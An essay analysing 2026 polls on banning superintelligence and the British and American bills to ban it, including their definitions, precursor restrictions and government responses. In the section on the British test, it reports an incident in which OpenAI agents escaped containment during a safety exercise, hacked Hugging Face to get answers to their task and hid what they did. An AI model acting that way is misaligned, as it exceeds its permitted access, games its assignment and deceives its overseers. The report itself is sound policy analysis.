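Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a poll of 1,004 likely voters conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. Of these voters, 69% agreed that "development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, "with strong public support", and 24% were not sure. Of the same voters, 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut down "powerful AI systems" promptly, and 14% were unsure. Some of the extra uncertainty about superintelligence may come from the word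 itself, which is unfamiliar and which the question left undefined. It may also come from the proposal, since a ban is a much bigger step than an off switch.

ControlAI's British polls show that support depends on the policy proposed. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports an October 2023 YouGov poll in which 74% of voters wanted policy to prevent AI from "rapidly" acquiring superhuman abilities, but only 60% wanted to prevent it outright. The results in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) were similar, with 73% in favour of halting the quick development of superintelligence and 60% in favour of prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. American polls also find more support for slowing AI down than for stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported this in its headline. When Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options,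 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

The alternative offered to respondents can matter even more. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

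Three polls from September 2026 covered different subjects. Data for Progress found 68% support for a proposal in Congress that combined a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported, so the result doesn't show how much support either measure had on its own. Bryson Gillette found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The research centre AP-NORC asked about AI in general and found that 64% thought it was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

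| Poll | Sample | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, October 2023 | British voters | Policy should prevent superhuman AI outright | 60% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
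| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 US likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | 69% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Ban more powerful AI, rather than set mandatory standards | 21% |
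| Data for Progress, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | More than 1,300 US likely voters | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Stop developing "powerful AI systems" until someone can evaluate their safety | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 (Mousicos) | 1,000 US registered voters | Oppose companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% |
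| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% |

### Why the polls cannot rank the terms

The table can't reliably rank the terms by public support, because the pollsters varied the request, the definition and the sample along with the term. Support ranged from 58% to 82% on questions about smarter-than-human AI or superintelligence. Some pollsters also asked people only whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to inflate support because many respondents agree with whatever they read.

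A pollster could settle the matter for voters with a split-sample experiment, as the random test of two statements would for lawmakers. Nobody appears to have published one comparing "superintelligence", "AGI", "frontier AI" and "powerful AI", but researchers have run similar experiments on other words. GovAI's *Appendix C* describes one from 2019 on what the American public understands by "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers gave people articles describing AI systems in human-like or neutral language and measured their views before and after reading.

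There is some reason to expect the term to matter. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in a 2023 American survey, the median forecast was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Many experts use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean the same thing. People who answer this way are probably not using the definitions that campaigners and lawmakers have in mind.

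The experiment would need more people than most of these polls had. Detecting a five-point difference between two terms, when support is around 60%, takes about 1,500 respondents per term, or 6,000 for all four. A standard poll of 1,000 people split four ways would reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points. The pollster should also run a second version that gives every group the same definition, because people might respond to how a term sounds or to what they think it means. A lawmaker could learn what voters want banned only from the second kind of response.

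## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence and the difficulty of defining it

In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States each put forward a bill to ban superintelligence. A criminal law has to define what it bans, though a pollster can leave the term undefined. The two bills define superintelligence very differently, and one published version of the American definition probably covers AI that people already use.

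### The British bill

Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI drafted it with support from parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to neutralise, circumvent or subvert public authorities (the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police). Out-Law News quotes almost the same words from the bill that Sobel introduced.

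This definition does not refer to human intelligence. A machine that was better than everyone at mathematics and biology would be legal if it could not get past the police, while a much narrower system that could disable the armed forces would be illegal. The definition fits ControlAI's reasons for the campaign, since the group fears losing control of AI, but it is very different from what most people mean by superintelligence.

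The definition also doesn't require the system to act on its own. Sobel and ControlAI had included that requirement earlier in the year in their "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be capable of all three. Under the September bill, a hacking tool that a hostile state directed at British intelligence might count as superintelligence.

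An individual who develops, deploys or operates such a system could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Development is an offence only if a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. The bill therefore probably poses a greater risk to Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than to companies that work mainly in the United States.

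### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the date as 3 September, but Sanders's office still called it "forthcoming legislation" in a press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios noted that the full text was not yet out. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the two lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September, when it still had no number.

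Accounts of the definition differ too. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a narrower definition in the bill of 23 September, which requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

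Both versions add a second test, for systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The early summary gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example, which is a much lower bar than disempowering everyone.

The first test in the early summary is close to common definitions of AGI, including the one Schuett and colleagues used. So a bill named after superintelligence would have permanently banned AGI as well. Changing "match or exceed" to "beat" and "a broad range" to "most" reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

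### Which definitions cover a model that already exists

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest public models of late 2026, is a useful test case. In November the research group Epoch AI published a hand-graded comparison of six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a datacenter. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against the employee standard. It scored 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which humans can solve every environment. But METR found in the same month that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation.

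| Definition | Does it cover Fable 5.2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement: outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | Epoch AI's staff still do better work |
| US summary, 3 September: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Probably | It does so in coding, translation, mathematics and much else |
| US bill, 23 September: beats humans at most tasks | Unclear | The answer depends on which humans and which tasks |
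| US bill, second test: could disempower humanity | Almost certainly not | No published result comes close |
| UK bill: could seriously damage security by defeating or evading public authorities | Probably not | A court could decide otherwise if "circumvent" includes hacking |
| UK amendment: compromises security, escapes oversight and upends international stability | Almost certainly not | It would have to do all three autonomously |

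The two uncertain rows matter most. Fable 5.2 arguably already passes the American test of 23 September if "human" means an ordinary adult, because few adults can write good software or prove theorems, but it fails if "human" means the best specialist in each field. The definition could determine whether Anthropic may continue to sell its main product, yet the intended meaning is unclear from both the summary and Stan's account of the bill.

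The British test would be hard to apply because nobody has published an evaluation of whether a chatbot could defeat the police. The closest evidence is an incident reported by Axios, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. This shows that the agents could break into a technology company's systems without being told to, but not that they could defeat an intelligence service.

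### Can a law define superintelligence?

The usual objection to a ban is that the term "superintelligence" is too vague. Anyone who risks prison should be able to know beforehand what is illegal, and a test that depends on an unspecified "human" makes that difficult. Tests based on power over governments are also hard to apply, because the only conclusive way to show that a system could overthrow a government is to let it attempt to do so.

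Supporters of a ban can reply that a campaign's slogan doesn't have to serve as the legal definition. When Congress banned "assault weapons" in 1994, it defined the phrase by naming particular firearms and listing features that would bring others within the ban. A law on AI could similarly name capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, and have experts test for them.

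I think that reply is basically correct, but gun manufacturers removed the listed features and went on selling very similar rifles. AI developers could likewise train a model to score just below a published threshold.

ControlAI's draft deals with this by leaving room for judgement. An improvement in a dangerous skill is "material" if someone with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful. The government may set thresholds, but a court can treat them only as evidence. This test is harder to game than a fixed score, but it leaves developers less certain about what is legal. The draft also contains slips that a court would have to sort out. For example, the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to a subsection on how often the minister must review them.

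### Acting before the system exists

A ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late, so both bills also restrict earlier stages of development. These restrictions would affect companies long before the ban on superintelligence itself did.

The British draft covers three kinds of precursor. The first is computing power. The draft sets no limit on it but would require major suppliers to record who uses their capacity and for what. The second is a list of skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. These count only when a system can do them without meaningful human direction. The third is automated AI research, which the draft would ban outright.

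The rules on skills are broad. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence, so it carries the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A beneficial purpose is no defence. A British security firm would seem to be committing a crime if it trained an AI agent to break into its clients' networks so that it could find and fix their weaknesses. So might a start-up whose agent learned to run a profitable online business unsupervised.

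As general-purpose models improve, they also tend to get better at hacking and persuasion, even if nobody trained them for that. Under the draft, if someone's work has materially improved one of these skills, a court presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the person ignored the risk or proceeded unreasonably, but a company would have to worry about the presumption every time it trained a better model. The draft is therefore a strict frontier-AI law as well as a ban on superintelligence.

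The American bill is blunter. Stan reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, one tenth of California's threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules, so a president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department.

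Roll Call also reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help people design weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to monitor. The difference matters because a ban on systems with any ability to deceive would cover the OpenAI agents that hid their cheating, and probably every leading chatbot. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, so he presumably has something narrower in mind.

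MIRI's proposed treaty relies even more heavily on computing power. The November 2025 draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor smaller ones, and require countries to track large clusters of AI chips. Outside estimates put GPT-4, a model from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the limit would rule out training GPT-4 again in the same way. MIRI sets the limit that low, and also restricts research, because better algorithms will let developers do more with the same computing power. These restrictions make sense if superintelligence would kill everyone and nobody knows how close it is, but they will seem far too broad to anyone who doubts either claim.

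### The case for naming AGI or automated research instead

If the restrictions have to start this early, perhaps campaigners should name an earlier target. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, argued for this in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the danger comes from having all three in one system. Companies could keep building self-driving cars, for example, which are autonomous but not general. He wants development to stop before AGI because, like Leahy and Alfour, he thinks AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence.

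Targeting AGI has the advantage of honesty, since it tells people roughly where development would stop. The main problem is that by late 2026 one can argue that AGI has already arrived, so a campaign to prevent it may have to ask people to give up products they use every day. Targeting AGI also doesn't guarantee a stricter law. Aguirre proposed capping training at 10^27 operations, a hundred times the level at which the American superintelligence bill would begin its pause.

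Automated AI research may be a better target. AI company staff argued for this in a July 2026 letter. It is the step that could turn a gradual advance into a sudden one. Because it is an activity, inspectors can look for it without deciding how intelligent a system is. Targeting it would also leave existing products alone, since people who use a chatbot for tasks like planning a holiday don't need it to be able to design its successor.

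It is difficult to decide how much automation is too much, because researchers already use AI to write code and run experiments. Under ControlAI's draft, automation goes too far when an AI system materially influences the aims or methods of research and no person has approved that research before each important stage. A company could comply by having an employee approve every stage. This would be a real safeguard if the employee understood the plans, but if the plans were too complicated or came too quickly, approval would be a formality and the research would speed up almost as much as it would without it.

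### How the two governments responded

British ministers had spoken of superintelligence as a serious possibility before the bill appeared. In February 2026 Luciana Berger asked in the House of Lords when it might arrive. Lord Leong answered for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When the Lords discussed AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a forthcoming bill on regulation for growth and to the work of the AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

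On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government declined to support it, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

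The letter helps show whether the people who signed ControlAI's earlier, milder statement would support a ban. By May, 93 members of the Commons and Lords had signed that statement. More than 70 then signed the letter, which explicitly backed a prohibition, so ControlAI lost surprisingly little support by asking for much more. The two groups may not overlap completely, though, and signing a letter is still easier than voting against one's own party.

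Sobel's bill was due on 13 November for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill. Its chances were poor, because private members' bills very rarely become law without government support. Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP, pursued the subject separately. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported on 26 October that Lake wanted restrictions on developing superintelligent AI and an international agreement. In November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, quoted him as saying that "we owe it to future generations to act while we still can". Both headlines used "advanced AI", a vague term that could cover almost any AI system.

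Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government had struggled to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham gave a partial answer in a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks. He has since indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

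Burnham took up the lawmakers' suggestion about the G20 but not their request for a ban. He warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, which is closer to automated AI research than to either bill's definition of superintelligence. This suggests that a politician can accept much of the campaign's argument without adopting its target.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled US Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It won public support from employees of leading AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Some natural allies were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured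 approach". Casar acknowledged that others objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement.

President Trump uses the word "superintelligence" to promote the technology that campaigners want to ban. In September he told the United Nations that he preferred the term to "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. If voters come to associate the word with a prize, they may think a ban would let China have it.

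Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill then, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. They can expect a more receptive Congress, but Trump could still veto anything that passes.
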